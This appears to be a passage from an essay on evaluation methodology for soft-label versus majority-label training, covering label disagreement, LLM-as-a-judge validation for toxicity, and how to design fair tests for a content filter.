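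Training on soft labels sometimes gives better accuracy than training on majority labels, even when the test itself uses majority labels. On a real dataset with confidence scores, de Vries and Thierens, in *Learning with Confidence*, found that soft-label methods predicted single labels as well as ordinary methods did and estimated confidence more accurately. But the choice of test can hide most of a method's strengths. In 2022, Plank observed that most papers proposing new methods for label variation still tested them against single labels. The organisers of the third Learning with Disagreements competition instead dropped the single-label score used in the previous edition (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). They tested only predictions of how raters split and of individual raters' labels, so a system that correctly applied one written rule could do badly.

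Even two sets of single labels can give different results. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, replacing the original test labels with a new majority vote raised the same models' measured accuracy by about 3%.

Making raters choose a single answer can also create apparent disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The usual procedure makes each rater choose one answer, combines the answers into one label, and picks the judge that agrees with it most often. That judge performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for raters who find more than one answer reasonable. If people who would accept either answer choose "toxic" to be safe, and a judge that would also accept either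 chooses "not toxic", they appear to disagree completely.

Guerdan and colleagues also point out that someone has to decide what share of raters must label a comment toxic for it to count as toxic, and that this is a policy decision. For quoted insults, the cutoff determines whether A's rule or B's counts as correct in the test.

A fair comparison of the two approaches depends on the system's purpose. If the system has to enforce a policy, people who know the policy should label the test items from scratch. If it has to forecast disagreement, the test needs many raters per item, none of whom supplied training labels. If it adapts to its users, the test should compare each answer with that user's own judgment and include users the system has no data on.

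The methods also need the same items, the same number of ratings and the same amount of training. Ali and colleagues could have repeated each majority label once for every person who rated the answer, which would have made the majority set as large as the full one. Each method should have its own decision threshold, chosen on separate data, and results should be reported separately for disputed and undisputed items. Even 50 quoted insults labelled by someone who knows the policy would be enough to tell whether the company's filter follows A's rule or B's.
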